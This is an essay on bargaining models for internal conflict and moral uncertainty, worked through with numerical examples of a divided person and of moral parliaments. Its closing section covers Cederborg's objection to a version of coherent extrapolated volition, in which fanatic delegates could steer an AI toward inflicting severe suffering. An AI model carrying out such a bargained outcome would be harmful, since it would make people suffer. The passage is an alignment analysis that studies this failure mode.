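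The same mathematics makes it harder to claim that the Nash rule avoids comparisons altogether. If we multiply the painter's utility by 0.87, the egalitarian and utilitarian rules both give 0.67, which is also the Nash answer. John Harsanyi proved in 1959 that such a scale always exists. When Nora follows the Nash rule, she acts as if a life of painting were worth 0.87 to the painter for every 1 that a life with the children is worth to the parent, though she never made that judgment. The 0.87 comes from the shape of the two utility curves, and it would have been 1 if the parent's utility had been 1 − x.

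### Testing the axioms inside one person

Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the two bargainers are equally skilled. That makes sense when predicting negotiations, since neither can outwit the other, but it doesn't show that symmetry is fair. It may not even be true of Nora, because the parent in her may be far better at making her feel guilty. Nash also assumed, for simplicity, that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. Inside one person this fails all the time, because every hour Nora spends in the studio is an hour away from the children.

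Someone who wants symmetry as a principle of fairness must therefore give another reason, for example that neither ideal deserves to count for less just because of which one it is. This is plausible for Nora, who endorses both ideals, but less plausible for a man who loves his work and has a weakness for slot machines, who could reasonably refuse to let the gambler in him bargain as an equal.

Even for Nora, symmetry depends on how we count her parts. She has a son and a daughter, so without changing anything about her, we could describe her as a painter, a parent to her son and a parent to her daughter, with √(1 − x) as the utility of each parent. The Nash product then becomes x(1 − x), and the share of time she spends painting falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The utilitarian sum becomes x + 2√(1 − x), which is largest when she does not paint at all. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky answers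 stay at 0.62.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, solve this problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They use the weighted Nash solution, weighting each theory by the person's confidence in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its weight between them doesn't change the answer. Likewise, if the two parents in Nora share the weight that the single parent had, her answer goes back to 0.67. But Nora is not unsure which of her ideals is true, so she has no degrees of confidence to use as weights. She would have to decide that painting and parenthood count equally before counting the parts, and the axiom of symmetry doesn't determine whether they do.

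The condition about shorter lists is easier to defend between people than within one. Nash argued that if two people would choose a certain bargain from a long list, they should be willing to agree to consider only a shorter list that contains it, so losing the other options should make no difference. Suppose Nora's studio starts closing for part of the week, so that she can't paint for more than 0.7 of her time, and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Under the Nash rule she still paints for 0.67 of her time. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the painter's best outcome is now only 0.7, so x falls from 0.62 to 0.50. The painter loses more than two hours a week because the studio has closed at times when Nora would not have used it.

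That looks unfair to the painter, and it encourages the tactics of self-command. In a week when she felt especially guilty about the children, Nora could shift the bargain against the painter by giving up the studio's spare hours, while telling herself that she had given up nothing.

It doesn't seem absurd, though, that an option no compromise will ever choose should affect which compromise is fair. Nora's ideal, complete devotion to painting, is such an option, and if it had never been possible, the painter would have less to give up. Comparing a divided person to a committee also led Schelling to expect that "irrelevant" alternatives would matter. But that is a point about how people behave, and a person who regretted behaving that way might want a rule that did better.

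On the numbers given, both parts have good reason to accept a compromise, even though a woman who paints for two-thirds of her free time is neither a wholly devoted painter nor a wholly present parent. If Nora tossed a coin between painting full time and parenting full time, each part could expect 0.5. The Nash division gives them 0.67 and 0.58, so each can prefer it to the gamble without admiring the mixture.

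The reason depends on the numbers, though, and the phrase "wholly devoted" suggests different ones. Suppose half the time achieves less than half of each ideal, so that the painter's utility is x² and the parent's is (1 − x)². An even division of time now gives each part only 0.25, while a coin toss still gives each an expected 0.5. The coin toss then satisfies all four rules. Nash allowed for this by counting an agreement to let chance decide who gains as a possible fair bargain.

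Between two people, a coin toss can be a good way to settle such a dispute. For Nora, it would mean that one of her ideals got nothing. If painting won, she would still care about being a good parent, and she would have no reason to think the toss had settled what sort of mother she ought to be. She might do better to give each ideal some years to itself. That would work if both could be postponed, but her children will grow up while she finishes her paintings.

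### Several people, each with several selves

Bade and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, study several divided parties, rather than one like Nora, who have to share goods with one another. Their main example is siblings dividing an inheritance, each with a spouse and children who will live with the family's share of the furniture and garden but want different things from it. Bade and Segal-Halevi point out that the mathematics also fits a single person who sees the options differently at different times, including someone with Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic preferences. They later retitled the paper *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents*.

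It is unclear what it means for a divided person to envy a neighbour. We could call her free of envy only if none of her selves would rather have the neighbour's share. This standard is demanding. Suppose one person cares only about giving to charity, another cares only about buying modern art, and a third has a self of each kind. To satisfy both selves, the third person must spend at least as much on charity as the first and as much on art as the second. She therefore needs more money than either of them, simply because she is divided. Bade and Segal-Halevi show that an efficient division that meets this standard always exists for two parties but may not exist for three or more.

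Alternatively, we could combine the selves' preferences into a single ranking and ask whether the person envies anyone under it. Bade and Segal-Halevi call a rule for combining them an aggregator, and require only that it respect any preference that all the selves share. Different aggregators can rank the same bundles differently. In one of Bade and Segal-Halevi's examples, the first of two bundles gives a husband a utility of 1 and his wife 2, and the second gives him 4 and her 1. If the family adds the square root of his utility to hers, both bundles score 3, so the family is indifferent. A plain sum would favour the second bundle.

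Two of the aggregators in their proofs, the Nash product and leximin, are relevant to Nora. Leximin helps the worst-off self first, and considers the next worst-off only to choose between options that are equally good for the worst-off. In Nora's case, it gives 0.62, like the egalitarian rule, because neither part can rise above that level without the other falling below it. Leximin and the egalitarian rule can differ when one part reaches a limit. If Nora could use the studio for only half of her time, strict equality would hold both the painter and the parent at 0.5, even though holding the parent back wouldn't help the painter. Leximin would give the parent the rest of the time, which would raise the parent to 0.71.

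Bade and Segal-Halevi use these aggregators to prove that any number of divided people can split goods efficiently so that every self likes its share at least as much as an equal share of all the goods, and no person's selves unanimously prefer what someone else has. The proof requires the selves' preferences to have a fairly ordinary shape. The guarantee to every self matters because a division can look fair according to a person's combined ranking and still leave one of her selves worse off than an equal share would.

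The theorem doesn't show that a divided person ought to follow either rule in her private life. Bade and Segal-Halevi describe their aggregators as notions of justice that a family might adopt, and use them mainly to prove that fair divisions exist. Their setting also has a natural baseline, since several people are dividing goods and each self measures its gains from an equal share. Nora has nobody to divide her free time with, so she needs a different baseline.

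## A parliament of moral convictions in one mind

Nora had no obvious way to decide how much say each of her ideals should have. For someone unsure which moral theory is true, a natural starting point is to give more say to the theories she thinks more likely. Several philosophers have modelled such a person as a parliament in which each theory she takes seriously gets delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she does whatever the delegates settle on.

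The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In a blog post, Bostrom (2009) called it a metaphor that he and Ord didn't think was literally correct, and acknowledged that it left some things open. A later post on the forum Less Wrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers to help make it precise.

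### How the delegates trade

Newberry and Ord (2021) give a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Before each vote, the delegates negotiate. They can swap votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Under ordinary majority voting, a theory's delegates would always win if they held 51 of the 100 seats, so they would have no reason to negotiate. If each option's share of the votes is instead its chance of winning, the other 49 delegates have a 49 per cent chance of getting their way, and the majority has a reason to offer them something. Suppose each side rates its own favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Without a deal, the majority can expect 0.51 and the minority 0.49, so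 both gain by voting for the compromise.

A real lottery could leave a person following a theory she thinks almost certainly false. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would realize that no lottery was coming, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they don't. This protects a minority only when there is a compromise to find. Otherwise the 51 delegates win every such question, even if the person faces a hundred of them.

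The delegates may also reject a compromise that looks reasonable. Newberry and Ord argue that if each theory finds the other's favourite barely tolerable, an option that both find fairly good would be better than either favourite. But two equal delegations will reject that option if both rate it at 0.4, because each expects 0.5 from the lottery.

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence that only human welfare matters, in which case she should order the pie, because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent confidence in a view that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in a view that counts both, and 20 per cent in a flat prohibition on pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would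 order the linguine, which two views with a combined 50 per cent of her confidence permit. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

The 40 delegates who care only about human welfare seem to have no reason to accept the curry in a vote about a single dinner, since it is the worst dish for them and they get nothing in return. Saying that they would be giving up very little means comparing their stakes with those of the other delegates, and the parliament was supposed to do without such comparisons. They would do better to agree on the linguine, which half the parliament already accepts. Conceding the curry makes sense for them only if the delegates are settling other questions too, because they can then ask for votes on something they care about more.

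Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how many questions the delegates should settle at once. If they settle each question separately, a person may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series open to her. Her choices can also go in circles, like those of Schelling's committee. If the delegates settle every question in her life at once, these problems disappear, but nobody could work out the result. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

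### Confidence as bargaining power

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. In their model the players are moral theories, and the person's confidence in each theory is its weight in the Nash solution. Each theory rates the options, and its gain from an option, G, is that rating minus its rating of the disagreement point. If the person has confidence p in theory 1 and 1 − p in theory 2, she should choose the option, or the lottery between options, that makes this product largest:

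G₁^p × G₂^(1 − p)

The model covers only theories that rank gambles by their average result. It leaves out, for example, a theory that ranks them only by their worst possible result.

Suppose there are two options, each favoured by a different theory, and disagreement would lead to the worst outcome on each theory. We can rate each theory's favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. A lottery that gives theory 1's favourite a chance q then scores q on theory 1 and 1 − q on theory 2. If p is the person's confidence in theory 1, the product q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p) is largest when q equals p, so a person who is 70 per cent confident in theory 1 should give its favourite a 70 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord's delegates would face the same lottery if they failed to agree.

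A good third option changes this. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two theories, and disagreement is worth (0, 0). At equal confidence, the compromise gives a product of 0.7, while a coin toss between the other two gives 0.5. The compromise remains the solution at any confidence in theory 1 between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding a small chance of theory 1's favourite to the compromise raises the value to theory 1 at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the value to theory 2 at a rate of 0.7. Both values start at 0.7, so theory 2 proportionally loses more than twice as much as theory 1 gains, and the change is worth making only if p, the confidence in theory 1, is more than 0.7. When p is 0.8, the solution is a one-third chance of theory 1's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

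The weights also solve a problem about how to count theories. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in egoism, but splits the 90 per cent equally among ten versions of utilitarianism that agree about the choice in front of her. If she followed her single most probable theory, she would follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. In the Nash product, the ten versions contribute ten factors of G^0.09, which multiply to G^0.9, the same as one theory with 90 per cent. For the same reason, Nora's answer didn't change when we counted her as a parent twice and split one weight between the two.

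### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test the model on Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the work on extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

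| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny settles the two choices separately, the theories recommend opposite options in each, so the solution is to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely. The average utilitarian rating is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4, which is 0, and the common-sense average is also 0. If she settles them together, with disagreement at −10 for each theory, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction. That combination is rated 9 under both theories, because it follows each theory's recommendation on the question that is more important under that theory.

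Jenny has the same options, theories and confidence in those theories in both calculations, and only the way we group her choices has changed. Separate coin tosses are also worse according to both theories, because they leave a one in four chance that she kills someone and supports the homeless, which scores −9 on both.

Jenny can't solve the problem by considering her current choices together, because she will face more choices next year and the same argument applies to them. Only a plan for her whole life would avoid the problem, and she can't make one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that any usable theory has to deal with small pieces of a life. They object that the answers for the small pieces needn't resemble the answer for the whole, and that there is no privileged way to divide a life into pieces.

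### Adding up instead of bargaining

The main rival to these models is maximising expected choiceworthiness. A person multiplies each theory's rating of an option by her confidence in that theory, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. This treats uncertainty about morality much as standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts such as the weather.

If Jenny's two theories share a scale, this method gives her the same answer however she groups her choices. Letting the two die is worse by 1 on the utilitarian theory and better by 19 on the common-sense one, so if she is equally confident in both, it is better by 9 on average. Funding the work on extinction is also better by 9. She can apply the method to each choice separately because neither theory's rating of one choice depends on the other choice.

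Finding the shared scale is difficult because it is unclear how to compare the wrongness of eating pork under an absolute prohibition with the loss of welfare that a utilitarian would count. Even with a shared scale, an improbable theory can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She reads that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, over a billion times the number of humans. She multiplies her tiny credence that insects feel by that number and devotes almost all her time and money to them. In the bargaining model, if she had only two options and one chance in a thousand of being wrong about insects, the option that helps them would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, however many insects there were. That holds if the disagreement point, the outcome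 when bargaining fails, is the worst option for each theory. With some other disagreement points, the option that helps insects could still prevail.

Ignoring the stakes also has a drawback. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that eating meat is harmless and 40 per cent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Giving up meat seems sensible, and expected choiceworthiness would usually support that. The bargaining model would instead give her a 60 per cent chance of eating meat. The model takes the stakes into account only when she has more options or is settling several questions together.

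Bargaining seems better suited to people who like to divide their donations. James, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, can't decide whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good. If every pound he gives to a cause does as much as the one before, maximising expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one cause, unless the two come out exactly equal. If he has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours poverty relief and 40 per cent in one that favours animals, he can divide the money 60:40 under the Nash solution. But he can equally well give the whole sum to one cause chosen by a 60:40 lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, the model supports splitting but doesn't explain why people want to do it.

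One version of expected choiceworthiness avoids the need to discover a shared scale by rescaling each theory's ratings until they are equally spread out, for instance by setting every theory's best option at 1 and its worst at 0. This version often agrees with the Nash solution. If three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories, both methods choose the compromise when confidence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, this version switches to one theory's favourite, while the Nash solution mixes the favourite with the compromise.

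In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of Jenny's two choices and James's lottery. They repeated this judgment in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, but in the published 2024 article they call it an open question which approach is superior. The later verdict seems fairer. Expected choiceworthiness handles Jenny's choices well when her theories share a scale, but nobody has shown how to find one for theories as different as hers.

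### Giving each theory its own budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a form of bargaining that works more like a market. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had already proposed giving each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it. In the later version, each theory's representative owns that share. Representatives trade only if both sides gain, and if they can't agree, each spends its own share on what it thinks best.

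Suppose a donor, Jane, is 60 per cent confident in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40 per cent confident in one that favours local soup kitchens. The two theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so she divides her money 60:40. If, under each theory, its favoured cause is five times as valuable as the other, she would maximise expected choiceworthiness by giving all her money to deworming.

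In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create more happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. If each representative spends half her savings, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. On both theories, bed nets that protect children from malaria do some good. Kaczmarek and colleagues rate a gift at 10f − 10c + 3m on one theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the other, where f, c and m are the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The even split scores 0 on both theories and the nets score 3 on both. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, although they are not the best option on either theory alone.

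Ownership also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose George has saved for a car and is fairly confident that he may buy it, but suspects that he is obliged to spend the money on bed nets. Both views permit giving the money away, but only one permits buying the car, so any doubt seems to favour giving. On Kaczmarek and colleagues' approach, the demanding theory controls only its own share of his savings, so he may give more than that share but doesn't have to.

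When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A person can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or block neither shaft, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is equally confident in a view on which every animal's life counts as 1 and a view on which a canary counts as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between the two views' favourite options is worth 15 on the equal view and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives of both views prefer it. Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8 for that option, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but both representatives would still prefer it with those figures.

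Sometimes the ticket holders have nothing to trade. If a person is 10 per cent confident that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery gives her a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three offer an alternative in which the person does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This is close to Newberry and Ord's trick, and it fails to protect minorities in the same way.

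Kaczmarek and colleagues' method of dividing the gains from trade also has a problem. They use confidence to determine what each theory owns, but they divide the gains by the unweighted Nash solution and say that the choice between weighted and unweighted solutions is unimportant for their purposes. It matters because the unweighted division depends on how we count theories. Suppose two theories can share a fixed gain, and each unit is worth the same to either theory, however much it already has. Each gets half. If we describe one of them as two identical copies, the product that the Nash solution maximizes has an extra factor, and that theory's share of the gain rises to two-thirds. Using confidence as an exponent, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do, would fix this without changing what each theory owns.

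In reply to the example of Jenny, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the money at the same time, so she should settle them together. Nobody can decide on a plan for a whole life, so she needn't try. In a preprint, they also note that their approach shares this problem with versions of expected choiceworthiness that rescale each theory's ratings.

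This rule is sensible for the case as described, but its answer depends on when Jenny learns about each choice. If she learns about the $1 million only after she has decided about the killing, she may end up with the combination that both theories rate at −9. Some of this is unavoidable, because she can't plan for choices she doesn't know about. It is odder that the rule would give different moral advice to someone whose memory can hold only one decision at a time.

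### When the delegates are ideals

In all these models, a theory's weight is the person's confidence that it is true. Rival moral theories can't both be true, so confidence in one limits confidence in the other. If only human welfare matters, for example, any theory that counts the welfare of pigs is false. Ideals can be compatible in a way that these theories are not. Nora may be certain that painting and bringing up children are both worth a life's devotion, and she would then have full confidence in each ideal.

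Nora is therefore ambivalent, which is different from being uncertain. If a perfectly reliable adviser told Kira which of her four views was true, she would know what to order. Nora already knows that both her ideals are worthwhile, so hearing it from the adviser wouldn't help her choose. She might also be uncertain about whether she has any talent, and honest criticism could help with that, but learning that she had plenty would leave her as torn as before.

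The same mathematics applies to ideals. If the painter in Nora has weight w and the parent has 1 − w, the weighted Nash solution gives painting a share of 2w/(1 + w) of her free time. Equal weights give two-thirds, as before. The problem of grouping choices also carries over. Suppose the opening of her exhibition clashes with an ordinary family supper, and her son's school play clashes with an ordinary evening in the studio. If she decides the two evenings together, she can go to the opening and the play, but if she tosses a coin for each evening, she has a one in four chance of missing both.

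The lottery between two options is harder to justify for Nora than for someone uncertain between two theories. It at least gives the uncertain person a chance of acting on the true theory, whereas Nora gives up something she is sure is worth having, whichever side wins. A compromise is therefore more attractive to her. An option that scores 0.7 under two rival theories falls short by the standard of whichever theory is true, but an option that scores 0.7 under both of Nora's ideals gives her most of two things she values.

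Nora can't use expected choiceworthiness, because she has no probabilities to multiply by. She could multiply the satisfaction of each ideal by a weight and add the results, but that is the utilitarian rule again, which needs a common scale. Either way, she needs a source other than confidence for her weights.

### Where the weights could come from

Nora might weight each ideal by how strongly she feels about it. Feelings are some evidence of what matters to a person, and someone who never longed for the studio could reasonably give it up. But feelings fluctuate, and if a good review raised the painter's weight from a half to three-quarters, Nora would paint 17 hours a week instead of 13. The bargain also affects her feelings, since she may long for whichever ideal she has lately neglected. And if stronger feelings mean more weight, the painter can gain by wanting everything more, which the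 Nash solution was supposed to prevent.

Time in command is easier to measure. Suppose Nora divides her free time equally in the first year, and each year afterwards weights each ideal by its share of her time the year before. The painter's share then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. After four revisions she has little more than an hour a week for her children, and that time keeps shrinking. The parent in her gets a lot out of a few hours, so the Nash solution always gives it a smaller share of her time than its weight, and that share becomes its weight the next year. Weighting by time in command would also favour a compulsion that fills most of a person's day, however much harm it did.

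Nora could instead ask herself, at a calm moment, how much say each ideal ought to have. This is the most promising source of weights, because she can use her feelings and past choices as evidence without being bound by them. It also lets the man who loves his work and has a weakness for slot machines give the gambler in him a weight of zero, if on reflection he wants that part of him to have no say.

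Her answer needn't be exact. If she can say only that the painter deserves between half and twice as much say as the parent, painting gets between 0.50 and 0.80 of her time. That range is wide, but the egalitarian and utilitarian rules gave wider ranges when she compared the two ideals' satisfactions with the same precision.

But Nora can endorse both ideals without knowing how much weight to give each, and her judgement may depend on where she makes it. In the studio she might think the painter deserves 60 per cent, and at the school gate 40. A simple average would be 50, but it gives both moments equal authority, which is close to assuming that the two ideals deserve equal weight. Kira can defend her confidence in a theory with evidence about what pigs and clams feel, but Nora has no comparable evidence that the painter's weight should be 50 per cent rather than 60.

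## What happens if the parts do not agree: choosing the disagreement point

Nora's results so far all measure each part's gains from its worst outcome, (0, 0). Suppose instead that the parent in her would get 0.5 without an agreement, while the painter would still get nothing. The Nash share of painting then falls from 0.67 to 0.41. At 0.67 the parent gets 0.58, a gain of only 0.08 over having no agreement. If Nora paints one hour less a week, that gain grows by more than half and the painter's shrinks by less than 8 per cent, so the product of the gains rises. The product keeps rising as she cuts back further, until she paints for about eight hours a week.

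A part that would do almost as well without a deal loses little by refusing one. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, the disagreement point rules out any agreement that leaves a party worse off than refusing, and it also strengthens a party that has little to gain from agreeing. The economist Rasmusen makes the related point that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

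When two people fail to agree, it is usually clear what happens next. The owner of the guitar, for example, takes it home. Nora's parts can't separate, and if they haven't agreed by six o'clock, she will still spend the evening somehow. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They think the task is to choose a disagreement point that makes the model's answers satisfactory. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but if we choose the disagreement point because we like the division it leads to, the bargain can't give that division any independent support.

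*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) treats the disagreement point as "a sort of null action" and doesn't regard specifying it as a significant assumption, but in Nora's case it may be the most significant one in the model.

### Four candidates

The worst-outcome point depends only on the options and what each part thinks of them, so finding it doesn't require knowing who is in control. However, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do. Giving cash to poor communities scores 10 on both views. Eradicating a disease that mostly affects people scores 15 if animals matter and 9 if they don't, and leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0. If Abdullah is equally confident in the two views, the worst-outcome point is (10, 0), and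 the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease.

He then receives a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with a huge number of random chemicals. It scores −50 if animals matter and 0 if they don't. He would never fund it, but it moves the worst-outcome point to (−50, 0), and the Nash solution switches to cash. The view that animals matter does worse because an option that scores very badly on that view has become possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by choosing the worst outcomes only from options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the rat experiments.

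Such options do not affect the random dictator point unless they are some part's favourite. If Nora's two ideals have equal weight, each has an even chance of taking all her free time, so the point is (0.5, 0.5). The Nash solution from there is to paint for 0.63 of her time. Unequal weights count twice, because the heavier part has both a larger exponent and a better fallback. If the painter has three-quarters of the weight, the weighted Nash solution is to paint for 0.86 of her time when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and for 0.89 when it is the random dictator point.

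The disagreement point is also undefined when a part has several favourite outcomes. Schelling's nicotine addict wants to smoke during his own hours and doesn't care what happens in the others. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studies two parties who know that one of them will be chosen at random to decide if they fail to agree. In his model, the chosen party may not pick an outcome if another would be just as good for it and better for the other party. Under that restriction, the addict would have to leave the other hours smoke-free.

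It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for Nora. If she spent her free time on neither ideal, the disagreement point would be (0, 0) again. If she made no plans, half her free time might go to the children, because they are in the house, and the rest to television. The point would then be (0, 0.71), and the Nash share of painting would be 0.26. If all her unplanned time went to the children, the parent would already have everything it wanted and no reason to bargain.

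The remaining candidate is the current conflict, which at least is really happening. Suppose the parent in Nora dominates. In a typical week she paints for two hours, spends just under ten with the children and loses about eight to guilt and indecision. The painter gets 0.1 and the parent 0.7. From that point, the Nash solution is to paint for 0.31 of her time, which is better for both parts than the current conflict. If the painter dominates, Nora might paint for twelve hours, give the children about twelve minutes of real attention and lose the rest. The disagreement point is then (0.6, 0.1), and the Nash solution is to paint for 0.84 of her time.

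The table compares these results with those of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which now gives each part the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other part below its own disagreement utility.

| Disagreement point | Painter, parent | Nash share of painting | Kalai–Smorodinsky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part's worst outcome | (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Even random dictator | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
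| Present conflict, parent dominates | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Present conflict, painter dominates | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Changing the bargaining rule shifts Nora's answer by at most an hour a week, while changing which part of her is dominant shifts it by more than ten hours. So if the present conflict sets the disagreement point, the arguments about axioms matter much less than how Nora happens to be living.

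Changing the bargaining rule does not end the dispute over the disagreement point either. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which the Nash solution seems unfair to one player. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats that player somewhat better, but under either rule the player has a reason to ask a third party to move the disagreement point slightly in a random direction.

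Even the present conflict changes over time. Nora might look like a painter in the month before an exhibition and like a parent in the school holidays, so the result depends on which stretch of her life we measure. With three or more parts, two of them may also combine. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which three parties get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own aims. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with 5. No agreement can give the third party its 15 and the others 8 each, so the first two have good reason to ignore any bargain that starts from (5, 5, 15).

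### A contest between patience and impatience

*Multiself Bargaining* (Henkel, 2021) derives the disagreement point from a struggle for control between two selves. Both get the same enjoyment from anything at the moment it happens, and they differ only in patience. Neither has authority over the other, unlike in the planner-doer model. If they don't agree, they enter a Tullock contest, in which each self puts in effort to control what the person does, and the one that puts in more is more likely to win. The outcome of this contest is the disagreement point, from which the selves bargain to the Nash solution.

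Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person can have 50 now or 100 one period later. The patient self doesn't discount at all, so it gains 50 if the person waits. The impatient self keeps only two-fifths of a reward's value for each period of delay, so it values the later reward at 40 and loses 10 if the person waits. Suppose also that each self's chance of winning the contest equals its share of the total effort, and that each chooses its best level of effort given the other's. Their chances are then proportional to their stakes, 50 to 10, and the patient self wins five times out of six. It puts in effort worth about 7, and the impatient self puts in about 1.4.

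If the person can split the choice, the Nash solution is to take one-sixth of the small reward now and wait for five-sixths of the large one. Each self gets what it could have expected from the contest without the effort of fighting, so the bargain leaves the balance of power between them unchanged.

If both rewards are a period further away, the patient self still has 50 at stake, but the impatient self has only 4. The share for which the person waits rises from 83 to 93 per cent, and with one more period of delay it reaches 97. The person is more patient about more distant choices, although neither self's discount rate changes. Henkel finds the same pattern in the full model, where preferences reverse smoothly instead of in the single jump that quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces. In the model, a person's choice can also depend on options he doesn't take. Both effects depend on the same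 parameters, so Henkel expects them to be correlated, which researchers could test.

### Does winning the contest give a part a better claim?

Even if the model predicts people's behaviour well, it would still favour whichever self is better at taking control, and that ability may have nothing to do with what the self deserves. If the person opens a locked savings account, the impatient self finds it harder to take control, so the settlement gives it less, although its preferences have not changed. Opening the account may be a good idea, but it is hard to believe that doing so changes what would be fair.

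If strength in conflict improves a part's share, each part also has a reason to prepare for conflict. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, studied this in a laboratory experiment. Subjects could put resources into production or protection, and if they failed to agree, the winner took everything. Most invested too much in preparing for disagreement, though many compromised even when fighting would have paid better. The subjects were separate people, and the parts of one person may not plan so deliberately. Still, if a month of guilt counted as evidence of bargaining power for the parent in Nora, that part would have a reason to keep the guilt going.

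The best argument for using the present conflict as the disagreement point is that a settlement may not last if it ignores that conflict. Suppose the parent now dominates and gets 0.7. The Nash solution from (0, 0) would have Nora paint for 0.67 of her time, which gives the parent only 0.58. The parent would do better under the present arrangement, so it will accept no more than 0.51 of her time for painting. If the painter dominates instead, getting 0.6 while the parent gets 0.1, both parts gain when Nora paints for 0.67 of her time, so that division needs no enforcement.

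This makes the present conflict a good test of whether a division could survive without outside help. A division can fail the test and still be fair, as when a person needs help from a friend or a bank to keep a reasonable promise. The parent may also dominate because Nora, when she thinks about it calmly, cares more about her children than about painting. In that case, her considered judgement could enter the bargain directly as a weight, and counting the parent's control as well would add only the effects of habit and guilt.

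### A part that wants the person to suffer

The random dictator point doesn't depend on who is currently winning, but it has a serious weakness. Cederborg raised it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, against a version of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should serve humanity's extrapolated volition. In that version, delegates representing billions of people negotiate as if a lottery among their votes would decide what the AI does. Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. They would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one. The other delegates fear the lottery, so they vote for the lesser punishment, which can be extremely severe if the AI can think of something far worse.

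Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The page had presented the parliament as protecting small groups with strong feelings, such as people who care about animals, because they can concentrate their influence on the decisions they care about most. The same feature also helps a small group that feels strongly about hurting others. In his example, 1 per cent of the population are trolls who can do 100 times as much harm with a given resource as anyone else can do good with it. They can demand that all resources go to their purposes in return for not doing that harm.

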